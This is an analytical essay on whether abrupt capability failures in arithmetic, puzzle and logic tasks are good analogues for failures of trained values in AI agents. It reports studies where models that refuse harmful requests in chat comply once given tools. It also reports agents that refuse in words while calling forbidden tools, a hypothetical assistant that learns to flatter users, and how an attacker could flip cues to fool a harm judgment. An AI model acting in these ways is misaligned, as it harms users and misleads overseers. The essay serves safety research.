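# Are capability cliffs in algorithmic tasks good analogues for failures of trained values?

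## The analogy and what would make it a good one

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, with examples and rewards, to follow instructions, answer honestly and refuse harmful requests. People who talk about a model's values usually mean what it learned from this further training. Nobody can check a model's values or skills in every situation it will meet, and models that do well on arithmetic or logic puzzles of a familiar size often fail on bigger ones. A *capability cliff* is an abrupt fall in task success once an input passes some length, depth or complexity.

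Some people take capability cliffs as a warning that trained values will also break suddenly in unfamiliar situations. Others reply that judging right from wrong is more like recognising a face than doing long multiplication, so it should get worse gradually. Their disagreement bears on the wider question of whether the capabilities of AI systems generalise further than their alignment.

Addition gives the plainest example of a cliff. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on every sum of two numbers below 100, written in the form 49+07=056. The model got 92% of those sums right, but only 0.02% of three-digit sums such as 241+320, which had nothing to carry into the hundreds. It got only 0.08% of the original sums right when they were padded with extra zeros, as in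 049+007=0056. Its training had included every digit-by-digit step needed for the longer sums, so missing facts can't explain the failure. The model is very small, and 92% is short of mastery, but more layers don't remove the cliff. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained transformers of 3 and of 60 layers on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits. Both did well up to that length, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond it.

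A failure of values can appear when a model acts as an agent, using software tools as well as talking. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 94% of harmful requests in plain chat but only 10% of the same requests when it was given suitable tools and told to act. That was the largest drop among eight models; the smallest was 15.5 points, for Gemma-4-12B. Some of Llama's drop must come from the instruction to act itself, but it refused only 55% of the requests when the tools were visible and it was told to answer in words.

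More recent and more capable models seem to be less affected. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested eleven models that take images as well as text, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and found that tools raised the rate of failed refusals by 5.7 points on average. The tools mostly helped the models inspect images, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one.

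Both the adder and the agent failed under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it now encounters. The adder was given one more column of digits, and the agent was given a set of tools and an instruction to use them. The question is whether the two failures have anything else in common.

### The argument from cliffs, and the reply

No single author states the analogy in full. What follows is a reconstruction from several, who each supply a part of it.

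1. Neural networks often learn shortcut heuristics in place of the rule that their trainers had in mind.
2. Shortcut heuristics hold up within the range that training and testing have covered, and break abruptly outside it.
3. Developers instil values by the same kind of training that produces skills.
4. So trained values may also rest on shortcut heuristics, and may break abruptly in unfamiliar situations.

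A *shortcut heuristic* is a learned rule that gives right answers on the training data without computing what the task requires. For example, the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1 when two numbers below 100 are added, so Shintani's adder could get it right by treating that position as a flag for whether a carry has arrived. Shintani fixed the layout problem by also training on the wider format, but the model's errors on real three-digit sums were consistent with it still using the hundreds column as a carry flag.

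Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, makes a much stronger version of the general claim. Wei argues that when a rule allows no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has learned something else, namely a statistical pattern that happens to match the right answers in training. This inference seems hasty, since people who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums. Wei also takes the collapse of transformers from earlier work rather than testing a transformer. But the weaker claim, that a good score in training leaves open which rule the model has learned, is secure. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) deliberately constructs faulty adders that reproduce the correct steps on the training data, so no amount of checking against that data would have exposed them.

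The link from skills to values is weaker. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) come closest to supplying it in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They point out that developers train and test refusal overwhelmingly on text, so a model that has learned to say it can't help may not have learned anything about how to act. If the model has in effect learned to "decline when someone asks for this in a chat", that would be a shortcut heuristic of the kind the argument needs.

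The reply goes like this:

1. Capability cliffs come from exact multi-step computation, in which each step must be right for the answer to be right.
2. Value judgments are fuzzy classification: they pool many partial cues, and no single cue is decisive.
3. Fuzzy classification degrades gracefully.
4. So capability cliffs give no reason to expect that values will break abruptly.

*Graceful degradation* is performance that falls gradually as the shift grows. Most people can recognise a friend in a hat, in bad light or from the side, though each difficulty makes them slightly less accurate. A request to empty a stranger's bank account may similarly be recognisable from its wording, the demand for secrecy, who would lose the money and the excuse that comes with it. If one of these signs is missing, the others still point to the same conclusion. In arithmetic, however, a single lost carry makes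 the answer wrong, because nothing else in the calculation makes up for it.

The reply fails without the claim about graceful degradation, which is an empirical claim about how learned classifiers behave far from their training data. This claim is easy to leave unstated because it can be mistaken for part of what "fuzzy" means.

Exact computation does not always produce a cliff, so the claim that cliffs come from it needs some care. Wei trained a 99-parameter network, a cellular automaton rather than a transformer, on 16-bit sums, and it stayed exact on every test up to a million bits. Several runs in *Differentiable Exact Learning* generalized from operands of at most 3 digits to operands of 5,000 digits. Both projects supervised their learners on the individual steps of the procedure, which is much more help than a language model gets from seeing finished sums. Still, addition required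 as many exact steps from these learners as it does from a transformer, and they showed no cliff. This supports at most a weaker version of the reply, that a wrong rule causes severe failures when a task requires exactness.

The two arguments are partly compatible, because a cliff may need both a shortcut heuristic and a task in which any error makes the answer wrong. On the padded sums, Shintani's model still predicted about 20% of individual characters correctly when given the correct preceding characters, but it got almost no whole answers right. The wrong rule caused the errors, and requiring every character to be correct turned them into near-total failure. A value that rested on a shortcut might therefore fail gradually in a task that pooled many cues. This would refute "abruptly" in the conclusion of the argument from cliffs but leave the rest of it standing. Even if the reply is sound,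 it doesn't show that values are safe in unfamiliar situations, because a judgment that gets worse gradually will still be bad if the situation is strange enough.

### Three ways a trained value can fail

The conclusion of the argument from cliffs is about trained values, but the reply's premise is about value judgments. A *trained value* is a model's disposition, acquired in training, to prefer, refuse or pursue certain things. A *value judgment* is the model's verdict on whether an act or outcome is acceptable, as distinct from what the model then does. A trained value can therefore fail even when every value judgment is correct, so it helps to distinguish three cases.

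**The model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless.** For example, someone might disguise the theft of patient records as routine administration, using a style that never came up in training.

**The model judges correctly but does not act on its judgment.** *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that each of six frontier models sometimes declined a request in words while calling the forbidden tool anyway. The Llama result probably belongs here too. Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by looking at the network's internal activity, with or without tools, but with tools the model needed a much stronger signal of harm before it refused. Information that researchers can read from a network is not necessarily a judgment the network has made, but the result does count against the idea that the model had simply stopped noticing the harm.

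**The system competently pursues another goal.** When this happens under distribution shift, it is usually called *goal misgeneralization*. Suppose an assistant was rewarded for answers that human raters liked, and it learned to aim for approval instead of helpfulness. Nobody will see the difference as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When the assistant later talks to users who can't, it skillfully flatters them.

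A capability cliff most resembles a wrong verdict. In both cases a question has a right answer and the model gets it wrong. A verdict that fails to govern action has no obvious counterpart in the adder, because the adder's only action is to give its answer. A cliff resembles the pursuit of another goal even less. Shintani's model arguably computes a different function from addition, and does so competently, but it doesn't pursue a goal, and it won't look for another way to reach one if the usual way is blocked.

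So the two examples at the start don't quite match. The adder gave wrong answers, whereas the agent, as far as anyone can tell, had the right answer somewhere and acted against it. People who cite agents' failures as cliffs in values need to explain why failing to act on a verdict should follow the same pattern as failing to calculate correctly. The reply has a similar weakness, because even if moral verdicts are as robust as face recognition, an agent may still not act on them.

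### Three tests of a good analogue

Two failures can look alike but be unrelated, so capability cliffs are evidence about trained values only if findings about one kind of failure help predict the other. Three useful tests are whether the failures have the same cause, whether they take the same shape as the shift grows, and whether the same remedies work on both. The cause matters most, because a shared cause would justify drawing conclusions about one from the other. Shape and remedies are easier to observe and are often the best clues to the cause.

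One test of the analogy is whether both failures have the same cause. A cliff in addition comes, at least in part, from a learned rule that fitted the training data but was not the rule of addition. The counterpart would be a refusal that depends on a feature that merely accompanied harmful requests in training, such as the chat format. If researchers could find that feature and show that removing it stops the refusal while the harm stays the same, the analogy would pass this test. The agent results could be a case of this, but they have other possible explanations. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the original request gets buried as tool outputs pile up, and that the model becomes occupied with describing what it has observed. That would be distraction rather than a faulty rule about harm. They also found that a fake zoom tool, which just returns the original picture, did about as much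 damage as a real one, so using the tool seems to matter more than what it returns.

The analogy is better if failures of trained values have the same shape as capability cliffs, where success stays high as the distribution shift grows, then drops almost straight down. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports this pattern in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Runs that scored at least 95% on expressions nested one and two levels deep fell towards chance immediately beyond that depth, although on some tasks only one run in five had reached 95%.

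Accuracy on arithmetic can also decline more gently, depending on how the problems are made harder. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) includes a test of sums with unusually long chains of carries, which random training examples almost never contain. Even on the longest chains, where the carry runs through all 20 digits, accuracy was 80% for sums in ordinary digit order.

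Failures of trained values are harder to plot because, while digits can be counted, there is no agreed way to measure how far a bank-transfer tool is from a conversation about fraud. Many experiments only switch tools on or off, and two points can't distinguish a cliff from a steep slope. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, found that violations went from 0% in text-only use to as much as 85% with tools. Takehi and colleagues have more points because they counted tool calls. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no call and rose steadily over one, two, and three or more. This suggests a slope but doesn't establish one, because the models chose how many calls to make, and the cases that drew more calls may have differed in other ways.

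**The same remedies.** When a model fails to add numbers beyond a certain length, training that exercises the missing procedure tends to help. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a six-layer transformer trained only on sums of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When they also trained it on related tasks at 32 digits, such as marking where the carries fall, some runs could add the longer numbers too. An unrelated task, copying out the first number, did not help, so the model needed more than exposure to longer numbers. In *Self-Improving Transformers*, a model that began with sums of 1 to 10 digits learned to add 20-digit numbers by training on its own answers to progressively longer sums.

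Researchers have reduced some refusal failures without any new training. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a model went on to make an unsafe tool call after refusing the request in chat. An explicit safety reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) cut this from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B. Takehi and colleagues reduced failures by repeating the user's request and picture just before the final answer. Neither step teaches a model anything about harm, so where one works, the model presumably already had the value but was not applying it. A reminder could not help Shintani's adder in this way, because the adder reads only digits and symbols and has no rule for the hundreds column.

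## Experiments on length, depth and composition

Better-chosen training examples helped Shintani's adder, and the order in which they helped shows that its sudden failure on three-digit sums had several causes.

### Addition past the trained length

*Length generalization* is success on inputs longer than those seen in training. Wei describes its failure as a sharp drop from near-perfect scores to guessing. The adder's scores fit that description, falling from 92% to almost zero with one more digit. To find the cause, Shintani repaired one fault at a time and retested the model after each repair.

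The first obstacle was the layout. When Shintani added zero-padded copies of the two-digit sums to the training data, accuracy on padded sums rose from 0.08% to 44%, but accuracy in the original format fell from 92% to 59%. Accuracy on real three-digit sums with nothing to carry into the hundreds stayed at zero. Three network designs with more built-in information about the roles of digits did not solve even the layout problem.

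The next fault was that the model used the hundreds column as a carry flag. After extra training on examples aimed at this fault, the model got the first two digits of the answer right on 69% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from 0.02%. The same amount of extra training on duplicates of familiar sums raised that figure to only 0.12%, so the content of the examples mattered, not their number. Yet only 3% of whole answers were right, because the model usually attached the wrong last two digits to the right first two.

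Shintani then trained the model to produce the last two digits given the correct first two. After this training, the model got 54% of whole answers right, compared with 31% for a control trained on the same amount of data. A two-layer version reached 73%. When the two-layer model got the first two digits right but the answer wrong, the mistake was almost always in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. A final set of examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

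So the score falls suddenly, but the fall has several causes. Shintani found them while repairing the model, and comparing scores on two-digit and three-digit sums alone would not have revealed them. A collapse in refusals might also have several causes. If so, a repair that barely changed the refusal rate could still have fixed one of them.

Wei's million-bit adder suggests that fixed depth may also cause cliffs. The adder applies one local rule repeatedly until nothing changes, so the number of rounds depends on the sum. A random million-bit sum takes 22 rounds, and one whose carry runs the whole way takes 1,000,001. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't take extra rounds for a longer carry unless it writes out intermediate steps. This is a plausible reason for a cliff, but Wei's experiments only show that a network built to repeat a local rule can avoid one. Repetition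 isn't enough, since the looped transformers in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* still had a cliff.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Small adders are very different from the models people use. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for cliffs in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller model distilled from R1. For comparison, they also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1.

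The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves needed, so five discs take 31 moves and eight take 255. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying actors and their agents across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an answer with any illegal move was marked wrong.

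Accuracy declined gradually as the puzzles grew, then dropped to near zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five discs, and the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. On the river puzzle, they mostly collapsed at three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. The number of moves therefore can't determine where the cliff falls across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few in training.

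Thinking delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on hard ones. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they mostly had plenty of room to write more.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came from the design of the test. Lawsen was plainly right that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The models had therefore been marked down for failing to solve impossible cases, which Shojaee and colleagues removed in a revised version. The collapse at three pairs remains, because that puzzle has a solution.

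Lawsen also objected that long answers run into the limit on output. At about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 discs. But the collapse comes well before that, as Lawsen accepts in the revised comment. Lawsen now argues that models stop early by choice, citing an answer in which a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the list too long. This could explain correct but unfinished lists, but not wrong moves, and with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255. So the limit on output length, real or perceived, accounts for at most part of the collapse.

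The most interesting objection is that the models may know how to solve the puzzle. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy. There were too few trials for a firm estimate, as Lawsen says, and the models may have memorised the program, which is a textbook exercise. Still, it is hard to argue that a model has no idea how to solve the puzzle when it can write a correct general method.

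Shojaee and colleagues also found that putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference on the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. Models collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. That seems right for the Tower of Hanoi. But the algorithm they supplied for the checkers puzzle is a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes the ones that lead nowhere. Following it by hand still requires a large search, so failure on that puzzle is much weaker evidence about whether a model can follow a given procedure.

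The remaining cliff is in execution, which makes the puzzles a closer parallel to some failures of values than the adder was. A model that can write the general method but can't produce the moves somewhat resembles an agent that recognises a harmful request and complies anyway. The likeness is limited because the model fails partway through a long task, while the agent may go wrong on its first action.

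The steepness of the Hanoi cliff depends partly on how success is scored and plotted. A model that got each move right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, would solve about 86% of five-disc puzzles and only 8% of nine-disc ones. The success rate would drop sharply with no change in the model, because each added disc requires more moves and one mistake fails the whole answer.

Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models fail because they pick each token partly at random, which makes a mistake more likely in a longer answer. They ran DeepSeek-R1 again with the randomness turned off, and it still collapsed, at eight discs rather than nine. This rules out random choice as the main cause. It doesn't rule out an accumulation of errors, since a model that always picks its most likely move can still be wrong. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because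 Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

### Deeper logic and longer chains

A task can also get harder when it requires deeper combinations of steps the model already knows. *Compositional generalization* is success on new or deeper combinations of familiar parts, and two studies from 2026 measure where models fail at it.

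Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. They scored each problem's complexity by adding a weighted count of its logical operators (such as "and", "not" and "if") to the number of inferences needed. They tested Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek V3.1.

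Accuracy held fairly steady over a range of complexity, dropped sharply within one or two intervals, and then settled near one in three, the score expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues compare this to water freezing. Larger Gemma models were more accurate at every level of complexity, while the smallest one fell quickly to chance.

This is the clearest report of a cliff outside arithmetic and puzzles, but its complexity scale is somewhat suspect. Zhang and colleagues took the square root of their raw complexity score because that version correlated best with the models' accuracy, so they partly fitted the scale to the failures they used it to measure. A square root also compresses the upper end of a scale, which can make a decline there look steeper. Taking the square root barely changed the correlation (from −0.391 to −0.399), so it probably doesn't create the drops, but how abrupt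 they look depends on the choice of scale.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the complexity at which accuracy starts to drop. Asking Qwen2.5-7B for step-by-step working raised its accuracy from 61% to 76% on the simplest third of the scale, but only from 38.6% to 39.4% on the most complex third. Training on problems of graded difficulty raised accuracy on the most complex third to 47% when the model also wrote out its working. They report that both methods improved accuracy, but the drop began at the same complexity as before.

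*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar et al., 2026) varied only the number of updates, from 5 to 50, within each of three tasks. In the first, the model tracked a 3×3 grid as its cells rotated and shifted. In the second, it tracked the values of seven variables. In the third, it tracked alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new tie could imply several more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy over 40 trials at each depth was as follows:

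| Updates | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 98% | 35% |
| 10 | 25% | 90% | 5% |
| 20 | 8% | 68% | 0% |
| 30 | 10% | 58% | 8% |
| 50 | 10% | 55% | 5% |

In the variables column, accuracy declines gradually. Chapra and colleagues explain such declines by a constant chance of success at each step, which they estimate at 98.7% for this task. That predicts 52% accuracy after 50 updates, close to the observed 55%. The same kind of curve fits the grid results poorly, predicting 48% after ten updates when Claude's accuracy was 25%.

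The alliances test starts at five updates, where no model got more than 35%, so it can't show whether the models handled two or three updates and then fell off sharply or could hardly do the task at all. The column looks like a cliff, and Chapra and colleagues describe it as a collapse that hits every model by the fifth update. However, their estimate that the best model drops below even odds after 4.7 updates comes from the fitted curve, not from any test at that depth. Each update can also require many inferences, since a new alliance can change what follows about many other pairs. Counting an update as a single step makes the failure look earlier than it would if the scale counted inferences.

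Chapra and colleagues tried several prompts on Claude at 15 updates. Claude got none of 20 attempts right, either with or without an instruction to restate every agent's beliefs after each update. Labelled slots for the agents raised accuracy to 20%. The researchers have no explanation for this improvement, and the figure is rough because it comes from only 20 attempts, but a limit that shifts with prompt formatting can't be due entirely to the architecture.

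### What moves the cliffs

More reasoning helps in some of these experiments but not in others. Step-by-step working did not shift the drop in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested got further with thinking than without. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a bigger effect. In standard mode, failures rose from 56.8% to 92.3% with depth, but they stayed nearly flat when the model could think. The results may differ because developers train reasoning models to make use of long working, so asking an ordinary model to show its steps is a weaker intervention.

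A model that can write and run code can avoid a cliff. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is equally short for 5 discs and for 15, so the model no longer has to get thousands of moves right itself. Lawsen's small test supports this for one famous puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose because they wanted to know what the models could do by their own reasoning. They compare this to a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand even though software can solve them. That was a fair choice for their question, but the version with tools is often more relevant to predicting what a deployed system will get wrong.

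Training data can also move a cliff if it has the right content. Training on marking the carries in long sums helped Cai and colleagues' transformers, but training on copying did not. Similarly, Shintani's duplicated sums failed because they gave the model more practice without correcting what it had learned wrongly.

The positions of these cliffs are already out of date. Although Chapra and colleagues published in 2026, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-chat, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and no models specialised for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues and Shojaee and colleagues didn't test the leading models of autumn 2026 either. Newer models very likely get further than eight discs, given how much thinking and size helped the older ones. We don't yet know whether their performance still falls as steeply when they do fail, which matters more for the analogy than the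 exact number of discs.

### What an experiment on values would have to match

To compare a failure of values with these cliffs, researchers would first need to know where it begins relative to training. That requires a scale of difficulty chosen before the results are in, such as the number of tool calls in a task or the number of innocent-looking steps across which someone has spread a harmful plan. It also requires test cases that lie outside the trained range, and Shintani shows how easy it is to get this wrong. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of all two-digit sums for testing, a simple procedure that combines the digit rules found in the other four-fifths gets every held-out sum right. The same procedure fails when particular kinds of carry appear only in the test. Similarly, testing refusals on a random sample of held-out chat requests would reveal little about agents.

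The steepness of the fall depends on the scoring, so experiments on values should report results under more than one scoring method. If an agent makes 200 decisions in a job and a single violation counts as failure, its success rate could collapse as jobs get longer even if each decision stayed just as reliable. The rate of violations per decision would distinguish this from a real change in how the agent behaves. Correct outcomes need checking too. More than half of Claude's right answers on the alliances task came after its working had gone wrong, and a model can likewise refuse a harmful request because of an irrelevant feature of the wording.

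If failures of values have the same cause as capability cliffs, extra reasoning and examples aimed at the faulty rule should often make refusals hold up further from training. Researchers would need a control with the same amount of unrelated training, like Shintani's, to tell a corrected rule from the effect of more practice. Tools seem to have opposite effects on the two kinds of failure. They let a model use a program to work out the moves of a puzzle, but Llama refused far fewer harmful requests when Rodríguez and colleagues gave it tools and told it to act. This may be because a program can do the calculation, but the model still has to decide whether to run it.

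## Theory: chained steps, pooled cues and the case for fuzzy judgment

The reply to the argument from cliffs rests on a contrast between exact multi-step computation and judgments that pool many cues. Two small probability models, a chain and a vote, make this contrast precise. Their reliabilities are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured in any AI system. The models support part of the reply, but not its claim that pooled judgments degrade gracefully.

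### A chain of steps

If a model gets each of a task's n steps right with probability p, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the answer, then the model gets the whole task right with probability pⁿ. The half-length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to 0.5. Solving pⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Success on 100-step tasks | Half-length in steps |
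|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and conclude, optimistically, that once step accuracy is high, a small improvement lets a model complete much longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the half-length by ten. By the same arithmetic, a loss of less than one percentage point can cut the half-length by nine-tenths, and a test of single steps could easily miss a loss that small.

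A chain with constant step accuracy does not produce a cliff when success is plotted against the number of steps. At 99% accuracy per step, success is 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. The curve falls fastest at the start and then flattens. Whatever the step accuracy, a task has to get about 22 times longer for success to fall from 90% to 10%.

This gives a rough test of whether accumulated errors can explain a cliff. Shintani's adder fell from 92% accuracy to almost zero when the sums grew from two digits to three. If each digit counts as one step, the chain model predicts 88% on the longer sums, so something else must have gone wrong. Accumulated errors could explain much more of the fall on the Tower of Hanoi, where four or five extra discs make the task 22 times longer.

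Step accuracy varies in practice, as Sinha and colleagues showed with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The main experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning.

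All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so conversation length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text learns to continue the pattern of the earlier text, including its mistakes.

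Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering did not show it. The reasoning version of GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If both figures are half-lengths, the chain model implies per-step accuracies of 99.97% and 99.84%, a difference few short tests would detect. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones can very likely complete more steps.

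A rising error rate makes the decline steeper. If the chance of an error grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, success falls from 90% to 10% when the task becomes less than five times longer, compared with 22 times longer at a constant error rate. Correcting errors has the opposite effect. A model with 99% step accuracy that corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective accuracy of 99.9%, which makes its half-length ten times longer.

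Both effects could also occur with an agent's values. A violation in the agent's history might make another more likely, just as one wrong total makes another more likely. Researchers could test this by planting violations in the history, as Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals. An agent that reviewed its own conduct might also recover from a lapse, which the simple chain model rules out.

### All-or-nothing scoring

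Suppose an unfamiliar format gradually lowers a model's step accuracy from 99.9% to 95%. A researcher who marks each step sees a decline of about five points, while one who marks the same 100-step answers as entirely right or wrong sees success fall from 90% to less than 1%. The second decline is steeper because scoring whole answers raises step accuracy to the hundredth power, so its steepness doesn't show that the model suddenly lost an ability.

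However, all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. If a payment goes to an account number with one wrong digit, it doesn't help that the other digits were right. But a steep curve under such scoring doesn't show that something abrupt happened inside the model.

Scoring each step separately can distinguish a drop in the model's reliability from the carried-over effects of earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues report turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model added properly to its current total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore doesn't spoil every later turn. Turn accuracy still declined, so the model was becoming less reliable at the individual steps.

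Compounding is a poor explanation for most failures to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B refused far fewer harmful requests when it had tools, but each request was scored as one decision, so there was no long series of steps in which small errors could build up. The explanation has to lie in how the model made that decision or how it acted on it.

### A vote among cues

Suppose instead that a model decides whether a request is harmful by a majority vote among 101 cues. Each cue points the right way with probability q, independently of the others. The verdict is right when at least 51 cues are right, so its accuracy is the sum of C(101, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ over k from 51 to 101, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k cues out of 101. The same calculation works for 1,001 cues.

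| Reliability of each cue | Vote of 101 cues | Vote of 1,001 cues |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 52% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48% | 34% | 10% |
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |

When each of the 101 cues is right only 60% of the time, the majority verdict is right 98% of the time. If 50 of the cues become worthless, so that each is right only half the time, the verdict is still right about 85% of the time. The reply's comparison of moral judgment to recognising a friend in a hat relies on this robustness.

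But the table also shows that pooling does not guarantee graceful degradation. Suppose a shift lowers the reliability of every cue from 55% to 45%. Each cue gets only slightly worse, but the accuracy of a 101-cue vote falls from 84% to 16%, and that of a 1,001-cue vote falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. Adding cues makes the fall steeper because pooling many cues turns even a slight tendency toward the right or wrong answer into near-certainty.

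So the reply also has to assume that an unfamiliar situation will disrupt only some of the cues, or disrupt them in unrelated ways. A hat hides a friend's hair but not their voice or walk. However, a harmful request that arrives through an agent's tools may lack the wording, tone and conversational setting that all accompanied harmful requests in training. If those cues are merely missing, the verdict becomes closer to a guess, but if they now suggest that the request is routine, the verdict can be reliably wrong.

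An attacker who wants to deceive the model can choose which cues to change. Suppose the attacker makes 10 of the 101 cues point the wrong way every time, while the rest remain 60% reliable. The verdict is then right about 81% of the time, and with 20 such cues this falls to about 33%. The attacker doesn't need to control most of the evidence, because the other cues are individually weak and together favor the right answer by only a small margin.

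Pooling also helps less when the cues share their errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more reliable because they contain redundant circuits whose mistakes partly cancel out. But when the researchers imitated this redundancy by combining outputs produced in parallel, they didn't get the improvement that came with size. One likely reason is that the same model makes many of the same mistakes on each attempt, and a vote can't remove those.

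Real networks also don't give every cue equal weight. If training gave one cue, such as the chat format, more weight than all the others combined, the model would appear to weigh many considerations while relying on a shortcut. Whether moral verdicts are fuzzy classification in the required sense therefore depends on what a particular network has learned as well as on the nature of moral questions.

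### From a gradual score to a sudden action

A gradual change in a model's judgment can produce a sudden change in what it does, because an agent either makes a tool call or doesn't. Suppose a model refuses whenever its estimate of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5. A harmful request starts at 0.80, and each piece of innocent-looking context lowers the estimate by 0.02. The model still refuses after 15 pieces, when the estimate is 0.50, but complies after 16, when it is 0.48.

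Whether this looks like a cliff across many requests depends on how similar the requests are. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve around the average. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the refusal rate falls from 98% to 2% between the 13th piece of context and the 17th. If it is 0.10, the same fall stretches from the 5th piece to the 25th. The average refusal rate can therefore decline gradually even when every request has its own cliff, so a gradual decline is weak evidence that any one refusal is stable.

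The threshold can also move. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would make the model comply with every request that scored between the two, even though its estimates had not changed. If researchers can measure the margin between a model's estimate and its threshold, they could see it shrink before refusals start to fail.

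### The dispute over whether value is fragile

The comparison between values and faces comes from an older dispute about how much is lost if an AI system's values are slightly wrong. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals that inherit human morality in detail shape it. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it spends eternity replaying a single perfect experience. He also imagines a mind that values the feeling of discovery or friendship but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or has any friends.

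Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. In the post he illustrates this claim, but he leaves most of its defence to a long series of earlier posts. The post is also about systems powerful enough to shape the whole future, a very different case from a chatbot judging a suspicious request.

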